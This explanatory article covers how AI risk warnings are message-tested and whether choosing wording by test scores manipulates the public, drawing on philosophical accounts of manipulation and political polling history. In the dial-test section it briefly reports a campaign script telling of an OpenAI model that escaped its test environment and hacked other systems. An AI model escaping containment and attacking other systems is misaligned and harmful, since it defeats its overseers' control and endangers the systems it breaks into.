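# Message testing of AI risk warnings and the charge of manipulation

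## How AI risk messages are tested

An AI risk warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence is doing harm or could do it, and it usually demands that governments or companies act. Some warnings are about proximate harms, which people face now or expect soon, such as job loss or danger to children. Others are about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The best-known warning about extinction is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

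Campaign groups and private citizens issue warnings too. PauseAI organises street protests, and ControlAI lobbies members of the British parliament. A private citizen's petition on the UK Parliament's website, *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, cited the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction from AI within 30 years.

Some people who write warnings about AI risk now test them first. In message testing, they compare versions of a message on a sample of people and choose the one that best produces the response they want. Critics say this manipulates the public. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what the tests measure, and the methods differ a good deal.

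### Why campaigners test

Groups usually test AI risk messages because they are disappointed by the public's response to earlier warnings. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that politicians regulate when voters press them to, and that voters are not doing so. About 60% of people in polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but respondents who rank public problems without prompting put AI below war, climate change and unemployment. The 2023 statement won wide press coverage, but web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, calls the same problem a "mobilization gap" in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors finance projects. PauseAI's largest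 protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

People who want the public to see AI more positively also study their wording. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the consultancy Teneo, is subtitled "Winning the AI Argument in the UK" and has separate chapters on persuading the public and persuading politicians. The contents page of Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* lists dial tests and A/B tests of political messages about AI.

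### One test from start to finish

Trippenbach works at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. The test he and his colleagues ran in October 2025 is a useful example because they describe most of its steps. They first drafted 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the drafts similar in length so that word count would not affect the results.

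The researchers recruited 1,063 respondents across the United States in two days through online survey panels, with quotas for demographic groups. They then weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote, counting some answers more heavily so that the sample would resemble the country.

Researchers also have to choose an outcome measure, the result used to judge whether a message succeeded. It can be concern, agreement, stated willingness to act, a signature or correct understanding. Trippenbach and colleagues used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling). Each respondent saw 15 screens, each with four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, and picked the most and least compelling. Over those 60 showings, each respondent saw each message three or four times.

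The comparison is mostly counting. Suppose that respondents see one message 3,500 times in all, pick it as most compelling on 1,200 occasions and as least compelling on 500. A simple score is

(1,200 − 500) / 3,500 = 0.2.

A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores zero. Analysts often fit a statistical model instead of subtracting worst picks from best picks, but the ranking is still based on the same choices. In the Seismic test, jobs and children ranked highest and existential risk ranked last, and Trippenbach and colleagues advised campaigners to lead with those top two topics.

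MaxDiff has an advantage over asking people to rate each message out of ten. Many respondents rate everything highly, and a forced choice separates messages that would otherwise get similar ratings. But the scores are only relative, so the best of 18 dull messages would still rank first. The scores also show which messages people pick as compelling, not whether those messages changed their minds. A respondent may well pick a sentence about jobs because she already believed it. Trippenbach and colleagues are making a forecast when they write that the winning themes have the most potential to mobilise people, because the exercise recorded only which messages people picked, not whether they went on to sign petitions or make phone calls.

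### Rating scales

The oldest and cheapest method is to show people a message and ask them to rate it. *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, a trial of messages about exercise, used a typical set of questions. Participants answered "Was the material convincing?" and two similar questions on four-point scales, and their answers added up to a score from 0 to 9. Some surveys ask people to rate how much they themselves changed. In a small pilot by Wilson on AI, respondents spent an average of three minutes reading about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned.

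Researchers can quickly screen dozens of draft messages by having people rate them, but the highest-rated message may not be the most persuasive. Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, tested this early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Over two rounds, they collected ratings of 56 messages from 1,596 people on a scale from 1 to 9. The highest-rated message, about the sacrifices of health workers, scored roughly half a point above a plain notice in the style of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They then tested four of the top-rated messages in experiments that measured how far people planned to change their behaviour, and none consistently beat the plain notice. In the first experiment, the highest-rated message had the smallest estimated effect of the four, though the differences could have been due to chance.

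*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study in which AI experts read short texts on AI safety. They liked an excerpt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell most, but their opinions changed too little for the researchers to be sure the readings had any effect.

Researchers still dispute how much to trust ratings. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* sets out both sides. Defenders point out that people who rate a message highly also tend to be more persuaded by it. Critics answer that this correlation is between people, while a campaigner needs one between messages. Some easily impressed people rate every message highly and shift their views after reading any of them, which produces the correlation even if the higher-rated of two messages persuades fewer readers. Newer evidence favours the defenders.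 In a study by Ma and colleagues, vaping-prevention advertisements that people had rated as more persuasive did leave participants less open to vaping much later. On a fair reading, ratings can weed out weak drafts but are a poor basis for choosing between two good ones.

### Dial tests

In a dial test, members of a focus group listen to a script and turn a dial up when they approve and down when they disapprove, while a computer draws the group's average as a moving line. *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot* (Mitchell, 2015) traces the method to a push-button machine for radio audiences that researchers nicknamed "Little Annie" around 1940.

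The line from a dial test shows which passage loses listeners' support, so writers can revise it right away. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds, in July and August 2026. The first script based its case for catastrophic risk on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and conservatives were unconvinced. For the second round, the firm replaced those names with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and it describes the result as "a sizable persuasive effect". The firm had also rewritten other passages, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the story.

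Mitchell is sceptical about how much can be concluded from the dials. The groups usually have fewer than 100 people, often recruited on rather loose criteria, so they cannot represent the public. People also rate an advertisement more favourably when it comes early in a session. The dials measure approval from moment to moment, which is different from learning or lasting persuasion. Mitchell quotes the media researcher John Baggaley, who found that a programme can score well throughout and still plainly fail in its main purpose.

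### Randomised message experiments

To learn whether a message changes people's minds, researchers must compare people who see it with people who don't. The early AI studies lacked that comparison. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video. The average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to the nonprofit's *Paper Summary*, but with no control group, some of that rise may come from respondents guessing what the researchers hoped to hear.

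A randomised message experiment deals with this by assigning people at random to different messages or to none. If average concern rises by 7 points among those who read the warning and by 3 among those who read about gardening, the estimated effect of the warning is 4 points.

The result of a message test depends heavily on what the message is compared with. In the first COVID-19 experiment by Pink and colleagues, one group read nothing and another read the plain notice. The messages worked better than nothing, but their persuasive techniques had almost no detectable effect beyond that of the notice. A campaign that tests its preferred script only against no message will nearly always get a favourable result.

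Social Change Lab used this design for AI in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. It measured their willingness to act after reading about AI harms and showed them a real petition, which more than a quarter signed.

Even a good experiment is partly artificial. Participants are paid to read to the end, they hear no reply from an opponent, and most answer questions within minutes. In its proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab lists the risk that messages that work in a survey will fail outside it. However, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares results from 317 studies and finds that the relative strength of messages is much the same whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. That evidence concerns measured effects on readers and does not support readers' own guesses about what persuades.

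### A/B tests of live advertisements

An A/B test runs two or more versions of an advertisement at the same time and counts what people do. In *Tell, don’t ask*, Shreedhar (2026) describes one she designed with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. In a London School of Economics summary, she explains that people asked beforehand said they preferred gentle, polite messages, but urgent ones did better among some 350,000 people on social media.

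An A/B test is more realistic than any survey, but it reveals very little about the person who clicks, who may have understood the message, misread it or been annoyed by it. The advertising platform may also show the two versions to different sorts of people, in which case the winning version did better partly because of who saw it.

### Comprehension, persuasion and accuracy

Almost all of these outcome measures concern persuasion. A test can also measure comprehension, and health researchers sometimes measure the two separately. *Perceived effectiveness rating scales applied to insomnia help-seeking messages* uses separate scales for how comprehensible and how persuasive a message is. The exercise trial likewise included both a question about being convinced and the statement "I learned something from the material presented". Such items measure only how well people think they understood.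 A stricter test would check comprehension with questions that have correct answers.

A comprehension test of the petition, for example, would check whether readers take Hinton's estimate of "10% to 20%" for one scientist's judgement or for a calculated probability. If many misread it, the writer would add a few words to clarify. A persuasion test would check whether the figure made readers more worried or more willing to sign. If the readers who misunderstood it were the most willing to sign, the misleading wording would score better than a clearer one.

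None of the scores above measures whether a message is accurate, and people can understand a false sentence. The Existential Risk Observatory counted any rise in a person's extinction estimate as a success and any fall as no effect, wherever the person had started. A reader whose estimate fell from 90% to 20%, the top of Hinton's range, would have counted as unaffected. Trippenbach and colleagues matched their drafts for length but do not describe checking them against evidence. They explain that vivid stories of present harm lead people to think the harm is more common than it may be, then recommend using such stories "regardless of how common they may be".

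Message testing can lead a campaigner to exaggerate without meaning to. Suppose she writes ten drafts, and two happen to suggest somewhat more danger than her evidence supports. If alarm raises scores, those two will tend to finish near the top, and she will choose one of them in good faith. Alarm does not always raise scores, since the extinction messages came last, but when it does, nothing in the method corrects for it.

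The remedy is an accuracy filter, which removes misleading drafts before anyone tests the rest for persuasiveness. Researchers already do something similar for other purposes. In *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, a study of straw-man arguments, 81 people judged whether each rewording of an opponent's view was faithful before the persuasion experiments began. Ordinary readers can judge a paraphrase, but a campaign would need specialists to judge a claim about extinction. Because specialists disagree widely, catching a misquoted estimate would be easier than deciding which estimate to quote.

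### The charge and the plain reply

An early version of the charge appeared in 2023 in the comments under the Observatory's summary. A reader who was planning a similar project did not want success to mean that "X% more people now have a new nightmare to stress them out". Someone from the Observatory answered that people can cope with bad news and have a right to hear it.

The charge is that a campaigner who picks a sentence because it scored well in tests is manipulating her listeners instead of reasoning with them. She chose the words for their effect and would have used others if those had moved people more. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, but many people would feel manipulated if they learned that a warning had been chosen this way.

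The simplest reply to the charge of manipulation is that every speaker chooses words with an audience in mind. A doctor who notices that patients mistake "a positive result" for good news will stop using the phrase, and no one thinks worse of her. A campaigner who skips the survey still chooses her opening sentence by guessing how people will respond, so on this view a test only replaces her guess with evidence.

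## What makes influence manipulative

The reply that a speaker has to choose some words also comes up in the debate about nudges, which are small changes to the way options are presented that steer people without removing any option. A surgeon, for example, can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to it when they hear about survival. Some defenders of nudging argue that, since she has to frame the facts somehow, she isn't being manipulative when she chooses the frame that leads to the better decision.

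A campaigner can't help influencing people through her choice of words, but some ways of choosing them may still be manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) illustrates this with a crowded subway train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't free to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Which word choices are manipulative depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

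A hypothetical campaigner wants signatures for a petition on AI safety and tests two opening lines. Wording A, which cites a real survey, reads: "In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 5%, and answers ran from near zero to well above 10%." (A median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers gave 5% or less.) Wording B reads: "Experts warn AI could wipe out humanity." More people say they would sign after reading B, so she uses B.

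Wording B is true, since plenty of experts have given that warning. But a reader can't tell from it how many experts agree or how likely they think the disaster is, and may well assume that most of them expect it.

### Between argument and force

In the opening example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons. He could now charm her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the drawbacks of her plan, nag her, or heighten a fear she already has about the plan. People ordinarily call such tactics manipulation. They are neither rational persuasion, which means offering considerations that bear on the question, nor force.

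Plenty of harmless influence also lies between argument and force. A job applicant puts on a suit for her interview, though one day's clothes are poor evidence of how she will work. A road-safety film shows a crash in detail to people who already know that texting at the wheel is dangerous. A good definition of manipulation has to count Irving's guilt trip as manipulation but not the applicant's suit.

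Most philosophers have looked for what makes influence manipulative in a fault in the target's thinking, or in the attitude of the person trying to influence the target. They have done so because an older idea, that manipulation bypasses reason altogether, as people once imagined subliminal advertising could, is too narrow. Tonya goes on thinking whichever tactic Irving tries, and a reader of wording B still draws a conclusion from what it says.

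### Too little reflection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he calls an attempt to influence someone manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" the person's capacity to reflect and deliberate.

Sunstein's opening example is a scene from the television drama Mad Men, in which an advertising man pitches a campaign for Kodak's new slide projector. He names it the Carousel, shows pictures of a once-happy family and talks about the ache to go home. The pitch contains no ordinary lie, but it ties the projector to childhood and does nothing to help viewers weigh its benefits and drawbacks. Sunstein thinks this sort of manipulation is fairly benign. Another of his examples, a political advertisement, is closer to a warning about AI. It plays frightening music while an announcer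 reads accurate quotations from an opponent, out of context, to make him look ridiculous and scary.

Sunstein adds that people who discover the manipulation often feel betrayed, and with good reason. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, which presents ideas from his 2025 book on manipulation, he still worries about influences that deny people "a fair shot at making deliberate choices". But he no longer puts much weight on a precise definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the book he proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation and argues that an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose.

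The usual counterexamples to Sunstein's definition are harmless influences that involve hardly any reflection, such as wearing a suit to an interview. Sunstein can answer that nobody needs to deliberate about a suit, so the little reflection it prompts is sufficient. But the definition then depends mostly on what counts as "sufficiently", and people who disagree about a case will disagree about how much reflection it called for. A public warning about extinction presumably calls for a good deal of reflection, which a seven-word headline can't prompt by itself, though a headline above a page of evidence might.

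### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulative action as an attempt to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and a person should not dwell on something that matters little to the decision at hand. The standard example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who gives Othello false beliefs about his wife, along with suspicion and rage that nothing she has done could justify.

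Noggle measures these failings by the influencer's own standards, so someone who spreads a false rumour isn't manipulating anyone if she believes it. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, on which the belief only has to be faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it. The difference matters for AI warnings because campaigners and their critics disagree about how much fear the situation warrants.

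Nagging is the best-known difficulty for this account. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times doesn't deceive her parents, but they give in anyway. Noggle has since widened his theory to cover such cases. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, he defends what he calls the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. He counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake, so the parents now count as manipulated. But nagging may not work this way, since a parent may sensibly decide that peace and quiet is worth the price of a phone.

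Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, raises a different objection in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, that the trickery account misdescribes manipulators' aims. In his view, they aim at some result, and the faulty beliefs and feelings are a side effect. The campaigner with two wordings fits this description because she wants signatures and would have been just as pleased if accurate beliefs had produced more of them.

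### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making" and illustrate it with two stories about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink.

In the first story, a woman's friends parade fine martinis in front of her until she gives in. Susser and colleagues say these friends led her into a bad decision but didn't manipulate her, because she could see what they were doing and take it into account. In the second, different friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads them and decides not to drink. These friends have manipulated her, even though she thinks not drinking is the better choice and they needn't have told her anything false.

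This account raises the question of how much a speaker must disclose. Sunstein asks whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues think not, because smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. But if the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking, the influence would be hidden in the way that makes it manipulative. People rely on ordinary assumptions about who is addressing them and why, and a manipulator exploits them.

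The standard counterexample is an open guilt trip. In a case by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her how sick with fear her parents will be if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. Susser and colleagues reply to such cases that the target either couldn't resist, in which case she was coerced, or could have resisted and simply acted on bad reasons. This reply is hard to accept, because guilt trips are among the first things people mention when asked for an example of manipulation, and it's a stretch to say that Janice's father coerced her.

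Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds that defining manipulation as successfully hidden influence makes too much depend on the victim. Under that definition, a salesman who flatters a car buyer hasn't manipulated him if the buyer happens to see through it, even though the salesman did everything he would have done to a more trusting customer. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation requires success, but they can still criticise the salesman who fails, because they have a separate term, "manipulative practices", for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people.

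### Indifference to reasons

All three accounts allow a campaigner to defend herself by pointing to her message. She can say that it gives readers plenty to think about, that it contains nothing she believes is misleading, or that its purpose is plain. Klenk proposes an account that removes this defence.

It builds on an argument by the philosopher Moti Gorin. Claudia Mills had earlier said that a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones and values reasons only as "causal levers", for what they make people do. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, points out that the second claim doesn't imply the first, because someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work better.

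Gorin's main example involves a kind of message testing. Candidate Green is running for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but she knows she can't win on that issue. She asks polling experts what moves voters, adopts the popular positions whether or not she agrees with them, and argues for them persuasively. Once in office, she pursues climate policies that most of her supporters oppose. Gorin thinks she manipulated her voters even if the popular policies were the right ones and the voters were responding to good reasons.

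Klenk turned this idea into a definition. A person acts manipulatively when she wants someone to do, think or feel something and chooses a method of bringing that about without regard for whether it will reveal to that person the reasons to do so. In effect, she would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk first called this "careless" influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he changed the word to "indifferent" because people took "careless" to mean lazy, and manipulators often plan with great care.

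Under this definition, a manipulator may sincerely believe that her target has excellent reasons to act. Klenk gives the example of parents who know that a rule is good for their child but enforce it by whatever means work. Similarly, a campaigner who is certain that AI threatens everyone, and that everyone therefore has reason to sign, is manipulative if she doesn't care whether her message shows people those reasons.

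Klenk's account poses the greatest threat to message testing because the tests usually measure agreement or willingness to act. A campaigner who chooses a message only by its ranking meets Klenk's definition of manipulation, whichever draft wins. The message may be accurate, and she may be open about how she picked it, but she has still chosen it without regard to whether it reveals reasons. The advice in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to tell vivid stories of harm, regardless of how common the harm is, comes close to this attitude.

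The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different content and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. The algorithm might settle, without anyone intending it, on influences that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. An A/B test on an advertising platform can work this way. Klenk thinks such systems can manipulate without any bad intention, since their function is to be effective and nothing in them checks whether they are showing people reasons.

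### Objections to the indifference account

The obvious objection is that this definition covers too much. Most shop assistants and advertisers want a sale and don't much care whether the customer understands the case for buying. A teacher who hands out gold stars because they get students to do their homework isn't trying to show them the reasons for doing it. The definition even includes muggers, and Klenk accepts that coercion may turn out to be one form of manipulation.

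He replies that manipulation, as he defines it, isn't necessarily bad. Calling the teacher manipulative describes how she chose her method and leaves open whether she did anything wrong. His reply is consistent, but it makes the charge against message testing much weaker. The critics mean that message testing is wrong, and if campaigners manipulate the public only in the sense that teachers manipulate children with gold stars, the critics still have to explain why it is wrong.

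Gorin's example also gives the account less support than it seems to. Candidate Green chooses her arguments for their effect, but she also hides what she plans to do in office, and most of her voters would object if they knew. Suppose instead that she told them, "I picked these policies because you like them, and I will carry them out." Some people would call that pandering and others democracy, but far fewer would call it manipulation. The hidden plan may therefore explain most of the reaction to the original story, in which case the example supports Susser and colleagues at least as well as Klenk.

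Finally, it isn't clear what it takes to care enough about reasons. Suppose the campaigner first removes drafts that are inaccurate or give readers no real reason to sign, then picks the highest scorer from the rest. On Klenk's earlier definition she isn't manipulative, because she hasn't disregarded whether her message reveals reasons. In 2024 he asked whether revealing reasons plays a "decisive role" in the choice, which is harder to settle because she used that criterion to narrow the drafts but used the scores to choose among those left. Klenk, who is writing about AI systems rather than campaigners, acknowledges that the account needs more detail here and that avoiding an overly broad definition remains a key challenge.

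### The two wordings compared

The four accounts differ on whether the campaigner who chose wording B was manipulative. Asking what each account would imply if A had won the same test helps separate complaints about the message from complaints about how she selected it.

| Account | Is choosing B manipulative? | If A had scored higher and she had used it? | What would change the verdict on B |
|---|---|---|---|
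| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | To some degree, since readers get little to weigh | No | She prints the survey figures next to it |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Only if she thinks it will give readers false beliefs or unfitting fear | No | What she herself believes about the risk and about expert opinion |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Probably not, if it plainly comes from a campaign | No, on the same condition | She disguises who is speaking or what the petition is for |
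| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes, if signatures were all she cared about | Yes, on the same condition | She would have dropped B if it gave readers no real reason to sign |

Whether she is tricking readers depends on her beliefs about both the danger and expert opinion. Suppose she privately puts the chance of extinction at 40%. She will then think strong fear is appropriate, so by her own standards she isn't tricking anyone into an inappropriate emotion. But she may also know that most surveyed researchers give far lower figures. If she expects B to make readers think that experts broadly share her view, she expects them to form a belief she knows is false, and her own estimate of the danger doesn't excuse that.

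Her beliefs are irrelevant under an objective version of the account, and apparently under Noggle's newer one too. The question is then whether B works by causing a mistake. A comprehension test would help answer it. If the readers who overestimate how many experts expect extinction are also the ones who sign, their mistake is probably why they sign.

Hidden influence is harder to judge than the table suggests. A reader who sees B on a petition page knows that somebody wants her to worry and to sign. She probably doesn't know about the test, but she can reasonably assume that campaigns try out their slogans, much as smokers can assume that a health department wants them to quit. But Susser and colleagues say that manipulators can exploit predictable weaknesses in people's reasoning by framing true statements in misleading ways. If B works because readers don't notice that it leaves out the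 odds, part of how it works is hidden even though its purpose is open.

Klenk's account is the only one on which the test itself counts against the campaigner. On this account, two campaigners could put up identical posters with wording A, yet only one of them would be manipulative. Readers could not tell which one from the posters alone. They would need to know how each campaigner chose her wording, for example whether she checked what readers understood or had ever rejected a high-scoring draft because it misled people.

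### Steering people like things

Even if the campaigner did manipulate her readers, a critic still has to explain why that is bad. Sunstein argues in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (2016) that we should keep three questions separate: what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might still be justified. People arguing over message testing often assume that answering the first settles the other two.

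The best-known explanation of why manipulation is wrong comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. People who reason with someone treat her as able to judge for herself, while a manipulator treats her more like a machine, looking for the lever that produces the movement he wants. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks this comparison to a machine is part of the concept of manipulation. A persuasion test invites the comparison because the campaigner tries different sentences and records which one yields the most signatures.

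The charge of manipulation is too broad if it assumes that only unemotional argument respects people. It would then rule out road-safety films and perhaps even the Golden Rule, which relies on people imagining how it feels to be on the receiving end. Fear can also be a reasonable response to danger, and a warning about a burning building should frighten the people inside.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo states the complaint more carefully. In his view, a manipulator arranges things so that people's own reasoning serves her plan, which undermines their efforts to respond properly to the reasons they have. This fits wording B fairly well. A reader may sensibly reason that experts know more than he does and are warning of disaster, so he should sign. If the campaigner left out the 5% because she expected readers who saw it to reach a different answer, she has used their good sense against them.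 The complaint is much weaker if she left it out because readers kept mistaking a median for a prediction.

Renzo applies the same reasoning to manipulation for someone's own good. On this view, a campaigner can't justify manipulating her readers by saying that they also want to survive, because she is still deciding for them what they should conclude.

### When manipulation might be justified

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. Hardly anyone would want Irving not to manipulate her. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation always counts against an action but can be outweighed. Others think there is only a presumption against manipulation, and that sometimes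 it doesn't count against an action at all, as when a footballer feints or a playwright works on the audience's emotions.

On the view that manipulation always counts against an action, Irving should still use an honest method if he has one that would work. The campaigner has such a method in wording A, so she can't simply argue that B is necessary. She has to show that the additional signatures from B justify using it. If 30% of people would sign after reading B and 28% after reading A, B would gain her only two more signatures per hundred readers, which is very little justification.

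The resemblance to Irving's situation is weaker than it looks, even for someone who believes that AI may kill everyone and could reply that her own situation differs only in having more lives at stake. The readers of a petition, unlike Tonya, are not about to commit murder and have done nothing to forfeit honest treatment. Irving also knows that there is a bomb, whereas the readers have to judge how likely AI is to cause extinction, and the campaigner has withheld the best short summary of what researchers think about it.

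Sunstein argues that if one cares only about people's welfare, the rule against manipulation is a rule of thumb. It usually works because people tend to know their own interests best, but it can go wrong when the manipulator is well informed and really wants to help. Campaigners on AI risk will naturally think they meet both conditions, and so will companies that want the public to feel relaxed about AI. That is a good reason not to let either side decide for itself when the rule applies.

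It may be possible to judge the campaigner without deciding whether she is a manipulator. Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics it is often better to identify what provoked the charge and ask whether that is objectionable. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it infringes some other right. On her view, if wording B wrongs its readers, it does so because it violates, for example, their right not to be misled about what experts think. They would have the same complaint if the campaigner had picked B on a hunch, without testing it.

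## Political campaigns and the AI advertisements of 2026

Election campaigns tested their wording long before anyone campaigned about AI. A campaign usually begins with a poll to learn which issues voters care about. Consultants then try out phrases on focus groups, and campaigns with enough money run randomised experiments on finished advertisements. Political scientists have studied this testing for decades, so the evidence on how much a campaign gains from it and what voters lose is better for elections than for AI advocacy.

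### Polls and crafted talk

In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Jacobs and Shapiro disputed the common complaint that polls turn politicians into followers. They studied Bill Clinton's attempt to reform American health care in 1993 and 1994, and the programme that Republicans in Congress pursued after winning the 1994 elections. They found that in both cases politicians chose policies that suited their own convictions and their allies' demands, then used polls and focus groups to find the words most likely to win the public over. Jacobs and Shapiro call this "crafted talk". Consultants from both parties admitted that politicians "don't use a poll to reshape a program, but to reshape your argumentation".

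Jacobs and Shapiro thought this harmed democracy because elections are supposed to let voters punish politicians who ignore them. A politician who describes an unpopular policy in popular language appears to be responding to the public, so voters find it hard to tell what he stands for. Jacobs and Shapiro called this manipulation, in the political scientist John Zaller's sense of leading people to opinions they "would not hold if aware of the best available information".

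Zaller's definition differs from the philosophers' accounts because it depends on what the audience would think if it knew more. A warning about AI would be manipulative if better-informed readers would be less worried than the warning makes them, and the number of drafts the campaigner had tested would not matter. This definition is hard to apply because someone has to say what the best available information is, and experts disagree about the risk of extinction.

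When the facts are clear, researchers can measure how much tailoring a message harms readers' understanding. Neil Malhotra and his colleagues studied letters in which senators explained their votes on an immigration bill. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Politicians Change Their Message to Appeal to Constituents*, nearly everyone who read an untailored letter could say how the senator had voted. Adding language about subjects such as border control, meant to please readers who disagreed with the senator, cut readers' accuracy nearly in half, even though the letter still stated the senator's position.

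But crafted talk often fails. Support for Clinton's health plan fell by about 20 percentage points in under a year despite the effort put into its wording. Jacobs and Shapiro think that tested language works better for raising doubts about an opponent's proposal than for selling one's own, and that it rarely changes people's basic values. Polls can also make politicians more responsive. In later research, politicians who saw opinion survey results moved their actual positions towards the majority's.

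### "Climate change" instead of "global warming"

The best-known tested wording in American politics comes from Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster. In a memo that circulated in 2002 and later leaked, he advised Republicans to say "climate change" because it was "less frightening" than "global warming". One focus group participant had said "climate change" sounded like going from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale. Luntz told his readers that the memo's wording had passed testing. He wanted to reduce alarm, whereas people who test warnings about AI usually want to raise it.

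President George W. Bush seems to have taken the advice. He used "global warming" often in his speeches in 2001 and hardly at all in 2002, according to CorpWatch's *Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy*. Years later, a survey described in *Americans care deeply about 'global warming'* confirmed Luntz's view that "global warming" alarmed people more than "climate change". But the switch may have backfired. The Sightline Institute describes a study in which Republicans were far more likely to say that "climate change" was happening than that "global warming" was.

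The phrase itself is hard to object to, because it is accurate and scientists already used it. Luntz's other advice was worse. He told Republicans to make "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue", because voters would change their views if they came to believe the science was settled. Yet Legal Planet (2009), a blog on environmental law, pointed out that he also wrote that "the scientific debate is closing". That comes very close to manipulation as Zaller defines it, since Luntz expected people to reach a different opinion if they understood the state of the science.

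Luntz later defended himself in the Frontline interview *Frank Luntz*, saying that he had done the research in the 1990s, when he thought the science was uncertain, and that his own beliefs had since changed. He was still proud of the wording, after many sleepless nights going over focus group tapes. Asked whether people who still disputed the science were wrong, he said no, because "I'm a language guy; I'm not a policy guy." This defence is weak because whether a phrase misleads people depends on the facts, so a person who chooses phrases can't leave the facts to someone else.

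### Message tests and push polls

People sometimes confuse message tests with push polls, which are campaign calls that pretend to be surveys. Callers might ask thousands of voters whether they would still support a candidate if they knew he had cheated on his taxes. Nobody analyses the answers, because the purpose of the calls is to spread the accusation. The main professional body for American pollsters, AAPOR (2022), condemns push polls as fraudulent, and the political consultants' association, the AAPC, decided in 1995 that they broke its code of ethics.

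A real message test may contain equally harsh questions, which AAPOR accepts, but the researchers want the answers. They typically interview 400 to 1,500 people drawn at random, ask about more than one candidate or both sides of an issue, and collect details such as age and education to compare groups. They name the firm that is calling but often hide the client, because knowing who it is could bias the answers.

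A message test can be legitimate in this sense and still lead to a dishonest campaign. But AAPOR also holds message tests to the ethical standards of any other poll, and asks whether they include "any false or misleading statements". If campaigns followed this standard, they would not test misleading drafts. A campaign could still rewrite the winning draft afterwards, and the standard protects only the thousand or so people who take the survey.

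### How much a campaign gains by testing

Campaigns usually keep their test results secret. For *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues obtained the archive of Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning groups. They analysed all 146 of its experiments on videos about candidates from the 2018 and 2020 elections. About half a million people watched one of 617 campaign advertisements or an unrelated video, such as one about texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

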